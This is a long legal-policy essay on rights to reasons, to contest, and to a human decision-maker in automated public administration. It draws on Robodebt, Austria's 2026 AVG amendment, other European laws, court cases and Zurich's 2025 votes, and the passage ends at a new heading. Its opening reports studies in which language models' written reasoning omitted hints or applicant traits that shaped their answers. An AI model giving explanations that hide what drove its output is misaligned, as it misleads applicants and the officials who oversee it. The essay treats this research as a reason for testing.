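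A factually correct letter may still omit what produced the result. Researchers test for this by changing a detail in the input and checking whether the model's explanation includes it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent of the time. Much newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but an authority would need to run similar tests before relying on a newer model's explanation of its output.

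In an experiment closer to what a benefits office does, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applications and varied details that indicated the applicant's race and sex. In realistic settings, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 per cent, in favour of black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning gave no indication that race or sex had affected their decisions.

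METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning is much more informative when the task is hard. If a model could use a hint only by working through several steps, it nearly always wrote those steps down. This finding is encouraging for complicated calculations, such as a pension based on 40 years of contributions. It is less helpful for a test like "reasonable efforts", because a surname can influence a judgment without any calculation.

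### Do officials give their real reasons?

Officials, too, may give reasons that leave out what influenced their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case and just under an hour to decide it. They varied a precedent and made the defendant more or less sympathetic in legally irrelevant ways. The defendant's character clearly affected the judges' decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

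Courts ask whether the facts stated in a decision are correct and whether they justify the result in law. They can ask the same about a letter written by a machine. Courts have never required reasons to describe what actually caused a decision, and many human decisions would fail that test too. A model's reasons are therefore not legally worthless just because they may not reflect its computation.

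Still, writing reasons can change an official's mind. Judges sometimes set out to justify a result, find that the opinion "won't write", and decide the other way. An official who can find no ground for refusing Irena may grant the permit. A language model told to justify a refusal will usually produce something plausible, so this check disappears if the authority decides first and then has the model write the letter. The check may survive if the model has to work through the facts and the law before it reaches a result, though the hint experiments suggest that this doesn't guarantee it.

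A model's hidden bias can also affect every applicant in the country, whereas officials have different prejudices, which partly offset one another. But a model is much easier to test. The city can submit Irena's file a thousand times with different surnames and postcodes and compare the results, which it cannot do with an official who remembers the file. Irena cannot run this test herself because she has no access to the model. A right to reasons would protect her better if it also obliged the city to run such tests and publish the results.

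## The right to contest

If the city's letter cites an income of 34,000 euros, Irena can see that the city used her income from the wrong year. To get the permit, she also needs the city to reconsider its decision and answer her. A right to contest entitles her to both. A challenge can fail at many points between the first letter and the final judgment. In Australia, people who challenged debts under the Robodebt scheme met obstacles at nearly every one of these points.

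### How Robodebt produced debts

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took earnings from tax records, which covered much longer periods, and spread them evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income someone had reported, the software treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150 in a fortnight (the figures and the rule are invented). The software divides the year's earnings of 13,000 dollars by 26 fortnights and assumes an income of 500 dollars in each. It then calculates an overpayment of 175 dollars a fortnight, or 2,275 dollars over the 13 fortnights on the benefit, although the student owes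 nothing.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. An article on Austaxpolicy notes that students were especially likely to be misjudged, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) adds that the departments already held data showing that many recipients' incomes fluctuated.

Normally the state has to prove that someone owes it money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how recipients under Robodebt had to disprove the debt with old payslips and bank statements. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job they had left five years earlier.

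The software raised 20,000 such debts a week, while officials had previously calculated about 20,000 a year. According to Carney, it produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government eventually had to repay or cancel 1.751 billion dollars. *Accountability and justice* used an earlier, lower estimate of the number of people affected. It reports that the government pursued about 381,000 people for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

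The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. It also found that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had omitted doubts about the scheme's legality from published reports.

### From the first letter to the court

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model by Lyons and colleagues in which a person must learn of the decision, learn that they can contest it, get an explanation and have a way to start a review. Public authorities usually also set a deadline, and a court may make the final decision.

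To contest an automated decision, people first need to know that software made it. Otherwise, they may not suspect a fault that affects thousands of others. Carney writes that some people who appealed knew by February 2017 that Robodebt was automated, but its exact method remained secret. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies that they use software for significant decisions. Few people read privacy policies, and a general policy doesn't tell an applicant who or what refused their claim. A sentence in the refusal letter saying that software made the decision would be more useful.

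To contest a decision, a person needs the data and the grounds behind it. Robodebt's letters did not explain the basis of the debts, according to UTS (2023), so people could not tell whether a debt was wrong. Even the experienced lawyers who challenged the scheme in the Federal Court did not fully know how it worked. The letters fell far short of the standard in Article 14 of the Framework Convention, which calls for enough information to contest the decision.

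A deadline lets the authority close its files, but it can expire before people understand what has happened. In Michigan, claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire that many never saw, and Austria's 2026 law allows two weeks. Counting the days from a letter that gives the reasons would be fairer than counting from the decision. Authorities need deadlines too. The Australian department allows itself 49 days for an internal review and sometimes takes much longer. At Robodebt's peak rate, the software would have raised 140,000 debts in 49 days.

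Whether a decision takes effect while it is being challenged may matter more than the outcome of the challenge. A person who must pay while waiting may give up, or borrow money to repay a debt that does not exist. Suspending the decision is straightforward when it imposes a debt or cuts a benefit that someone already receives, but it does not help a new applicant like Irena, because suspending a refusal gives her no money. She would need a provisional payment or a very quick review.

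The reviewer must be able to change the result. The New Daily (2026) reports that in Australia's aged care system, not even the Administrative Review Tribunal, the independent body that reconsiders government decisions, can do this. The reviewer must also be free to consider facts that the software ignored. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". If the software considers five factors, the claimant should be able to use a sixth to show medical necessity.

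Sometimes there is no decision that a person can legally have reviewed. Carney reports that under Robodebt, the department often delayed or refused to make the formal decision people needed before they could go to the tribunal. Australia also uses an algorithm to sort jobseekers into different employment services. The result affects which conditions they must meet to keep their benefit, but it does not count as a decision they can take to the tribunal.

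In a reasoned answer, the reviewer should say whether the person's objection was right and why. The tribunal gave such answers in around 210 cases in which it ruled against Robodebt. Those rulings were private. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a published ruling, but the government never appealed, so thousands of people with the same complaint never learned that others had won. The Royal Commission found that the government had avoided appeals to keep the scheme going.

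A court can bind the authority, but only if the case reaches a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton sued over a Robodebt debt in 2019, the department withdrew the debt before the court could rule. In the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, a Federal Court order declared her debt unlawful in November 2019. By then the scheme had run for more than three years. Carney contrasts this with a 1977 case about unemployment benefits, which the High Court decided within months.

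The court could help because Robodebt was illegal. If a future parliament authorised a similar method by statute, a judge might have no ground to stop it, however inaccurate it was. A constitutional guarantee could provide that ground.

### One debt in 2,000

Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal, or roughly 400 out of 794,000. Even if the tribunal had corrected every debt it reviewed, nearly all the false debts would have remained. People had to go through two rounds of internal review before they could go to the tribunal, and nobody knows how many gave up along the way.

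The tribunal's rulings did not correct the averaging error in other people's files, so the government could repay the few who appealed and keep collecting from the rest. An agency that wants to save money has a reason to do this, because the people who do not appeal pay for the scheme.

The department made the problem worse by not marking which debts came from Robodebt. When the Royal Commission wanted to count the tribunal cases, staff therefore had to search the files by hand for suspiciously steady incomes. An agency that does not record which program produced a decision cannot easily find the other people affected by a fault.

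### Why appeals are needed beside audits

Since appeals catch so few errors, a government might prefer to audit its software rather than pay for individual reviews. Many American proposals for regulating AI rely on audits and risk assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people also need an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions. They think this right would protect fairness and consistency and make the decisions more legitimate.

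An audit might show that a program wrongly refuses 3 claims in 100, but the audit does not restore anyone's benefit. Auditors also look for the faults they expect. Irena knows that her employer filed its returns late and that her father was in hospital, but an auditor who sees only the register does not know either fact. Appeals and audits can also support each other. Bellovin and Dempsey (2024) observe that a single challenge can reveal an error that affects the whole system.

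Kaminski and Urban classify procedures for contesting decisions by whether the law fixes the details in advance and whether it gives people grounds on which they can win. Article 22 of the GDPR does neither. For example, it gives a bank's customers a right to contest an automated decision, but it doesn't set a deadline or specify when the bank must change its decision.

The American Digital Millennium Copyright Act sets out a detailed procedure. If a website removes a video after a copyright complaint, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice. The website then generally restores the video within 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues, and it does not have to decide who is right. The EU's right to be forgotten, by contrast, gives people grounds to have a search engine remove certain links about them, such as outdated ones, but search engines largely had to design the procedure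 themselves.

The American Fair Credit Billing Act lists the billing errors that credit card customers can dispute and gives them 60 days to write to the card company. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within 90. Meanwhile, the customer does not have to pay the disputed amount.

This last model seems best suited to a benefits office, because the statute already defines who is entitled to what. An open-ended right adapts more easily to new technology, but it lets the authority design the procedure, and Robodebt showed how an authority might misuse that freedom. A 1974 law gives Americans who dispute a hotel bill clearer protection than Australians had when their government used software to claim they owed it thousands of dollars.

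### Correcting the other files

In a collective action, one case covers many people, including those who would never have sued alone. It can compensate people for a faulty system but is usually too slow to stop it. The Robodebt class action led to a settlement in 2020 worth 1.2 billion dollars, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. SBS News reports that about 45 per cent of the members who received compensation got less than 100 dollars. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers sought more compensation. On 23 June 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended, the Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars for about 125,000 people, an average of 3,800 dollars each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

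A duty to reopen like cases would make the authority act sooner. If a tribunal found that the averaging method was wrong, the authority would have to find and recalculate every debt based on it, whether or not the people affected had complained. Australia has taken some steps in this direction. The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old one in 2024, can publish important rulings without naming the claimants, and a senior panel can give guidance for similar cases. The tribunal can also refer a widespread fault to ministers, the department and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government revived. The department must report within three months on what it has done, but it does not have to correct the other files.

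The first referral, in December 2024, concerned software that had assigned people's earnings to the wrong payment periods and caused at least 100,000 wrong payments. The council declined to hold an inquiry, but the department paused debt recovery, and parliament later settled the matter with a retrospective law and a compensation scheme. In Britain, after similar findings about the main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, the government refused to rebuild the system because of the cost. A duty to reopen decisions would be expensive in such cases, but without one, the people harmed by the software's errors bear the cost.

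Automatic suspension would limit the damage while the authority investigates. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly permits collection. That would protect only people who object. A stronger rule would suspend the whole program once a tribunal found a fault likely to affect many others. One mistaken ruling could then stop payments or checks for millions of people, so the rule should probably cover only harmful decisions, such as new debts and penalties, and allow a quick appeal.

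A more recent Australian case shows why such a rule might be needed. Since April 2022, the law has given officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of jobseekers who miss certain requirements, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. Carney reports that the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after it recognised the problem. In October, Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of the severest penalties were about to resume. The department said it was changing the software and training staff, but welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

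The Royal Commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Carney would give it enforcement powers so that it could act without waiting for complaints. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions but gave few details. Chaney's bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions. It was still before parliament in September, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

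### Who complains

A right to contest favours people who know their rights, write well and have time to pursue a case. Carney cites research that burdensome procedures fall hardest on people with the fewest resources. Wealthier people may also avoid automated systems altogether and get human attention instead, an advantage Levesque (2024) calls "analog privilege".

Complaints can also mislead the authority about where its errors are. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 graduates because of one fault and 1,000 people who left school early because of another. If 10 per cent of the graduates and 2 per cent of the early leavers complain, the authority receives 100 complaints about the first fault and 20 about the second. It may fix the first and overlook the second, although both harmed the same number of people.

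Some people find it very hard to complain, which is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, but abolishing appeals would not help them. They would lose the chance to appeal with help from a lawyer or relative, and other people's appeals could no longer expose the faults that affect them. Legal aid lawyers brought the court cases that helped end Robodebt, including for people who had never complained.

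The inequality depends largely on how much work the procedure requires. Irena should be able to object by phone or at a counter, without naming the legal error, and the office should obtain records another authority already holds. If the office also checks a random sample of uncontested decisions, it can find faults affecting people who never complain. A duty to reopen similar cases would then give those people the same correction as someone who hired a lawyer.

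## The requirement of a human official

Irena can challenge a refusal on the ground that the office counted the wrong weeks. She might also object that no person decided her case. If the law requires a human decision-maker, this objection could succeed even if the software counted correctly. Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires one, but it has an exception for decisions authorised by law, so the answer usually depends on national law. Austria long required an official to approve almost every written ruling. In autumn 2026 its parliament voted to let authorities issue many rulings without that approval.

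### What the Austrian constitution requires

The rule was in section 18(3) of the General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG), which governs most dealings between Austrians and their authorities. *Austria* (Zußner, 2026) explains that a ruling without an official's approval was void, as if the authority had never issued it, so Irena would not have had to show that 22 was the wrong number. The rule had exceptions, notably in tax law, which treats automated rulings as approved.

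The constitution is less strict than the AVG was. In 1980 the Constitutional Court considered a computing centre that processed cases for municipalities (VfSlg 8844/1980). It held that each ruling must be traceable to the will of the body legally responsible for it. The requirement was met if an official approved the printout, or if the responsible body approved the program and the staff who ran it had nothing left to decide.

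The Court went further in 1987 (VfSlg 11.590/1987). According to the government's explanatory notes on the 2026 bill (Österreichisches Parlament, *Erläuterungen*), the Court held that a ruling needs neither a signature nor an identifiable official, and need not originate in a particular person's mind. But the authority named on the ruling must actually have initiated it and be able to exercise a determining influence on the automated process. An outside computing centre could not issue rulings in an authority's name on its own initiative.

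In this case law, the Court required the authority to keep decisive influence. An authority can meet this requirement by approving a program once, without any official looking at Irena's case. The digital rights group epicenter.works describes the case law as requiring a human official to keep decisive influence, which would be a much stronger requirement.

Both judgments concerned programs that always produce the same result from the same data. An authority that approves a program to compare 22 with 26 has in effect decided all such cases in advance. But if a language model reads Irena's letter about the hospital, nobody at the authority has decided beforehand how much weight to give the letter. Zußner reports that some scholars want the authority to approve every change in how a learning system works. Others, including Zußner, think the original approval can cover such changes if the result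 is still sufficiently attributable to it.

In 1980 the Court accepted automation because the people running the computer had no discretion. A model that weighs Irena's letter has some discretion, so approving the model once may not be enough. But a minister also answers for officials whose judgments nobody can predict exactly. The Court has not yet had to choose between these arguments.

### What section 18a allows

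The National Council, the lower house of parliament, passed the amendment on 23 September 2026. The governing parties ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS voted for it, and the FPÖ and the Greens voted against it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). The Federal Council, which represents the provinces, approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, 2026, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*). The amendment takes effect at the end of the day on which the government officially publishes it.

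The government's bill of June 2026, Österreichisches Parlament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, lets the highest authority in a field, such as a federal minister or a municipal council, list by regulation the matters that software may decide alone. If it has not listed a matter, the authority that handles the cases can do so. The facts, the legal questions and the state of technology must make the matter suitable for automation. The new section 18a does not distinguish between software that follows fixed rules and AI.

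An authority must keep a determining influence on the process, as the Constitutional Court required. At a minimum, it must sufficiently understand how the system works, have a documented test phase before use, be able to intervene, and check rulings while the system is running. It must announce on its website which matters it automates and state in each ruling that software alone produced it.

The government expects more testing for AI than for fixed-rule programs, and wants authorities to be able to trace the training data. As a rule, a system may not change its own way of producing results. But the authority needs only enough information to make a well-founded forecast of what the system will do, which is a considerably lower standard than knowing every result in advance.

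A person who receives an automated ruling has two weeks to challenge it in writing and need not give reasons. If they do challenge it, the ruling lapses, whether or not it was correct, and an official must make a new one. This is close to an unconditional right to a human decision, and stronger than most rights of appeal. Zußner thinks the constitution requires a right like this if people cannot comment before the software produces a ruling, because a hearing in court would come too late.

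The challenge has a drawback for someone who wants money from the state, because it cancels the whole ruling. If software granted Irena 600 euros a month and she thought she should get 800, a challenge would cancel the 600 euros too, and she would have to wait for an official's decision. Some people in her position will probably accept the lower amount rather than wait.

The bill also changes what happens when an authority breaks the rules. If no regulation or other law allows automation in the matter, or the ruling lacks the authority's electronic signature, there is still no valid ruling. But if the authority skipped the test phase, the ruling is merely unlawful, and it becomes final unless the person, who is unlikely to know about the missing tests, challenges it within two weeks.

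Under the government's design, people can challenge only the official's new ruling in an administrative court, so judges will rarely examine an automated ruling or the system that produced it. A general constitutional challenge may be more likely to clarify the limits. One third of the National Council's members can ask the Constitutional Court to review a federal statute, and the FPÖ and the Greens together have enough seats to do so. The Court has not yet ruled on the amendment.

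### The arguments in Vienna

Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, presented the amendment as a way to improve service and reduce bureaucracy. In APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), he argues that the administration must keep pace with people who already bank and book appointments online. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), he assured a parliamentary committee that only mass cases, such as similar grant applications, would qualify, not individual building permits. A ministry representative added that AI would not assess evidence.

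These assurances are narrower than the bill, which does not mention mass cases. The government's notes accept automation even where an authority has some discretion, if the authority can decide in advance how to use it. An employment office might therefore define "reasonable efforts" as eight job applications a month, and Irena's father would become relevant only after she challenged the refusal.

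The opposition supported some of the digital reforms but not AI rulings under such open rules. Michael Schilchegger of the FPÖ said that letting AI issue rulings without a human was "highly dangerous" at present, and he wanted parliament itself to specify the permitted areas. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens complained in APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026) that nobody in the committee could say which AI systems authorities would use, where they would run or who would control them. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), the independent member Veit Dengler considered the risk too high unless the rules treated AI and ordinary automation separately.

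The epicenter.works open letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026) accepted full automation of low-risk mass cases by fixed rules. It opposed rulings by language models without a final human check, citing the government's AI assistant "ida", which had invented a minister. Its proposed exclusions included asylum and social assistance. It also objected that each of the roughly 2,092 municipalities could decide what to automate in its own affairs.

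epicenter.works' *AVG-Novelle* (2026) cites error rates of 17 to 33 per cent for specialised legal AI. These come from a Stanford test of tools available in 2024, and are a poor guide to current models. The group's more lasting objection is that the bill sets no error rate at which a system fails its test phase. An authority could document that its software wrongly refuses one claim in ten and use it anyway, as long as it considered the matter "suitable".

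Critics also compared the two weeks people have to challenge an automated ruling with the two months in which an authority can cancel or change it on its own initiative. The government describes this power as an emergency brake for faults that affect many cases. The authority can use it only once the person can no longer challenge the ruling, and an official must make any new ruling. Such a power would have been useful against Robodebt, because an authority can act without waiting for each victim to complain. But the authority has no duty to use it, and may also use it to take away a benefit. The Austrian bar association (ÖRAK) asked in its *Stellungnahme* (2026) whether people would have to repay money they had spent in good faith. The bill only tells authorities to spare acquired rights as far as possible.

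The bar also insisted that a human must bear final responsibility. Compensation claims against the Austrian state generally depend on fault, and it is unclear whose fault counts when a ruling can be attributed only to "the authority". It might be that of an official who approved an inadequately tested system, but a claimant would have to prove what that official should have known.

An earlier draft let people object to automation before the ruling. The bar warned that many would not know about this right, and suggested telling them on the application form. The government removed the right instead. Objecting in advance would have been more useful to Irena than a challenge after weeks without money, because she knows from the start that her case depends on a letter.

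### Germany, Finland and Sweden

epicenter.works called Austria an "absolute outlier" in Europe, but acknowledged that it might have missed comparable laws. The description is fair if one compares Austria with Germany or Finland.

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if another legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, meaning an area in which courts defer to its judgment. The section may still allow authorities to automate some decisions that require judgment. German courts fully review the meaning of many vague terms, so an authority applying such a term may have no margin of assessment.

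A separate German rule, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, covers social benefits. Software may decide a case unless there is reason for an official to handle it. The office must also take account of important facts that the person has provided and the automated procedure would miss.

Finland's general rules on automated decisions took effect in May 2023. A few years earlier, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman had criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without a clear legal basis, partly because it was uncertain which officials were accountable. Under Eduskunta's *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd* (2022), an authority may automate a decision if the case does not require individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The legislation covers only rule-based automation (Hirvonen, 2023). People must be able to request reconsideration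 free of charge, and software may not decide the request (Finlex, 2023). Authorities must also disclose their automated procedures. The Finnish patent and registration office, PRH, publishes its formal decision to put each procedure into use.

Sweden, like Austria, permits automated decisions in its general administrative law. Since July 2018, section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed decisions to be made by one official, by several officials together, or automatically. The section does not exclude discretionary decisions or the use of AI, and it requires no test phase. In 2022 Sweden extended the permission to most decisions by municipalities, which handle social assistance. Other laws may still limit automation in a particular field, and Swedish agencies have mostly used fixed rules. But as written, the Swedish permission is broader than the Austrian one and has fewer safeguards.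 Austria is more unusual in expressly preparing its general procedural law for machine learning.

| Country | What software may decide alone | Could it decide whether Irena made "reasonable efforts"? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Suitable matters listed in a regulation | Possibly, if the authority sets criteria in advance |
| Germany (social benefits) | Cases that give no reason for an official to step in | Probably not, if she explains what happened in March |
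| Finland | Cases that fixed rules can settle | Only after an official has assessed her efforts |
| Sweden | Any matter, unless another law prevents it | The general rule does not prevent it |

### Does a decision need a mental process?

An Australian court took nearly the opposite view from the Austrian Constitutional Court. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the taxpayer, Pintarich, owed tax and a large amount of interest. An official entered some details into a template, and the tax office's computer generated a letter offering to settle the debt for about 839,000 dollars, including interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest and said the letter had been a mistake.

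The Full Court of the Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The official had never considered whether to waive the remaining interest, so the letter contained no decision on it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must keep up with how authorities make decisions. He was concerned that an authority could otherwise disown its automated letters.

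In this case the state benefited because no human had made a decision. The same reasoning could harm someone like Irena, who might receive an automated refusal and then learn that there was no "decision" to appeal against. Australian social security law avoids this by treating a computer's decisions as those of the head of the department. Without such a provision, the Austrian test seems fairer, because it lets a person hold the authority to a letter that it caused its computer to send.

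### Human judges

The requirement of a human is much firmer in the courts. Article 92 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, entrusts judicial power to "the judges". It does not define the term, but most German lawyers take it to mean human beings. Article 97 supports this reading, since it makes judges independent and protects them from dismissal or transfer against their will, a protection that would be pointless for software. But the drafters of 1949 did not have machine judges in mind, so they cannot have deliberately rejected them. The Federal Constitutional Court has not had to decide the question.

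German courts automate orders to pay undisputed debts. A creditor applies, and a computer issues the order without anyone checking whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object, and if they do, the dispute can go before a judge. The procedure resembles Austria's new one, but it does not show that software may act as a judge, because the computer does not decide the merits of the claim.

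Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by a "tribunal". In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights defined a tribunal by its function of deciding matters on the basis of law after a set procedure, which software might conceivably do. But in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the Court held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, which includes moral integrity as well as technical competence. Even an accurate program can hardly have moral integrity, so the Court would probably require a person, although it has not yet ruled on the question.

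Zußner reports that, according to prevailing opinion in Austria, judges must also be human because of judicial independence and the right to one's lawful judge. An Austrian administrative court must establish the facts itself and give its own reasons, so it could not simply adopt the result of a benefits office's software. The bar nevertheless wanted the AVG amendment to exclude these courts explicitly.

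A human judge may still consult a machine, and Colombia's Constitutional Court considered the limits of this in judgment T-323 of 2024. A family had asked the courts to exempt their child, who had autism, from fees for therapy. The first judge ruled in the child's favour, and a judge in Cartagena upheld the ruling on appeal in January 2023. The appeal judgment included several legal questions put to ChatGPT, along with its answers. One question was whether a child with autism was exempt from such fees.

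The Constitutional Court held that AI may not replace a judge in assessing evidence, reasoning about a case or deciding it. It found no violation of due process in this case, because the judge had used ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying a decision. Judges who use AI tools must disclose that use, check the answers and protect personal data. The Court also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2024.

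Usually only the judge knows whether the decision came before the question to ChatGPT. The Cartagena judge was unusually open about using it. A judge who asked first and adopted the answer could produce a judgment that looked the same as one by a judge who decided first, and the parties would have little chance of proving that a machine had in effect decided their case.

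## Writing the rights into constitutions

Austria's governing parties needed only a simple majority to let authorities issue rulings that no official has approved. But they lack the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, so they had to keep the Constitutional Court's rule that an authority must have a determining influence over its software. Britain has replaced most of its ban on solely automated decisions, and the EU may loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. Anyone who wants protection that outlasts the next parliamentary majority therefore has a reason to seek it in the constitution.

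### What constitutional rank adds

A constitutional guarantee binds parliament too, so a majority that wants to remove it has to amend the constitution. This usually requires a larger majority, a referendum or a second vote after an election.

If a new act had software decide every unemployment claim and abolished appeals, the help a claimant could get from a court would depend on the country. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can declare an unconstitutional statute void for everyone, while any Greek court can refuse to apply one in the case before it. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional, so a new constitutional right there would bind parliament, but judges could not enforce it against the act.

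Many constitutions let parliament restrict rights if the restriction passes a proportionality test. Courts ask whether the restriction pursues a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the people affected.

Suppose the new act would save 20 million euros a year (all figures in this example are invented). Saving money is a legitimate aim, though courts are often reluctant to accept it as the only reason for restricting a right, and the software clearly helps to achieve it. The software refuses 40,000 claims a year. If a tenth of those people asked an official to look again, at 100 euros per review, the reviews would cost 400,000 euros and the state would keep 98 per cent of its saving. The government could reply that the milder measure is slightly less effective because offering reviews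 is still more expensive than offering none. The court would then have to weigh 400,000 euros against leaving 40,000 people unable to ask an official to review their refusal, and the act would probably fail.

When a parliament authorises fully automated decisions by law, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't require it to show that the automation is necessary.

However, a right's constitutional rank does not determine how much protection it gives. Due process is a constitutional right in the United States, but George Eldridge still lost his disability benefits before he got a hearing.

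### A rule that is hard to change

Constitutions are hard to amend, which protects outdated rules as well as good ones. Since 1791 the US Constitution has guaranteed a jury in many federal civil cases worth more than twenty dollars. That was a considerable sum at the time, but the amount has never changed.

An outdated right to a human decision could do more damage. Suppose a constitution requires officials to decide 200,000 claims a year, and software becomes more accurate than they are, with 3 errors in 100 claims against their 8. Keeping the officials would mean 10,000 more wrong decisions a year, and parliament could not change the requirement with an ordinary act. In Greece, where a revision may not begin until five years after the last one, the wait could add 50,000 errors.

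The rights to reasons and to contest a decision carry much less of this risk, because people would still need them to correct the software's remaining errors. A right to a human decision on request also does less harm than a rule that officials must decide every case, because most people could keep the software's result.

### Zurich's two proposals

The clearest popular vote on a constitutional right against machine decisions took place in the Swiss canton of Zurich on 30 November 2025. The Pirate Party had launched an initiative for a right to "digital integrity", an idea of its former president Alexis Roussel. According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, Roussel wants the law to treat misuse of people's data as harm to the people themselves, much like harm to their body or mind.

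The initiative derived six rights from digital integrity: the rights to be forgotten, to live offline, to information security, to protection against the use of data without consent, not to be monitored, measured and analysed, and "not to be judged by a machine". This last right had no exceptions. The German word for "judged", *beurteilt*, can also mean "assessed", so the right might have covered the red flag on Irena's file as well as the refusal of her claim. But the initiative was only a general request, which the canton would have had to turn into constitutional text after a yes vote, so nobody could know how strict the final rule would be.

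Kantonsrat Zürich's *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden* (2025) sets out the milder alternative that the cantonal parliament offered voters. Under it, a natural person, not an algorithm alone, would "as a rule" make decisions that restrict constitutional rights. This would have covered far fewer decisions. Refusing someone a benefit does not necessarily restrict a constitutional right, and "as a rule" permits exceptions without specifying who may make them or on what grounds.

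### The debate in the cantonal parliament

Parliament debated both texts on 12 May 2025 (minutes in Kantonsrat Zürich, *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»*, 2025). Benjamin Krähenmann of the Greens argued that the public cannot see how algorithms reach decisions, so the state's actions become practically impossible to trace if algorithms decide alone. This is a good argument against a complex risk score but a weaker one against a program that compares 22 with 26. Krähenmann also expected a human decision to protect people from discrimination, which assumes that officials discriminate less than software does.

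Nicola Yuste, a Social Democrat, said that as far as anyone knew, no authority in Zurich left such decisions entirely to an algorithm, but that parliament should rule them out anyway. This is easier to do before an authority has built its procedures around a program. Gabriel Mäder of the Green Liberals wanted the protection stated prominently in the constitution rather than in the small print. In 2021 the cantonal government had said it saw great potential for AI in areas including child protection and criminal prosecution, and Mäder complained that the government still had no consistent process for checking such systems.

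The right-wing SVP and the liberal FDP opposed both texts. They argued that existing rights were sufficient, that limits on automation would be expensive, and that the matter belonged at the federal level. Isabel Garcia of the FDP warned of a patchwork of cantonal rules. Opponents also said the initiative raised false hopes, because a canton can bind only its own authorities, not private companies. This objection is weak against the clause on machines as it applies to the state, since a canton can regulate how its own officials decide.

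Jacqueline Fehr, who spoke for the cantonal government, made the most general argument, which was that the important decisions are made in legislation, where parliament can weigh competing interests and voters can demand a referendum on the result. A right without exceptions would prevent parliament from weighing those interests, whereas the words "as a rule" would allow it. Fehr called it an open question whether another constitutional article would help at all. Her argument is stronger in Switzerland than in most countries, because Swiss voters can stop a statute that weakens their protection. Where voters lack that power, they must either trust the parliamentary majority or bind it with a constitutional right.

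Parliament rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5 and adopted the counter-proposal by 100 to 75. Krähenmann predicted that the opponents would lose the public vote heavily. Instead, 74.61 per cent of voters rejected the initiative and 55.63 per cent rejected the counter-proposal, according to Swissinfo's *Voters prevent Zurich from imposing 30km/h limit on main roads*.

### Geneva and Neuchâtel

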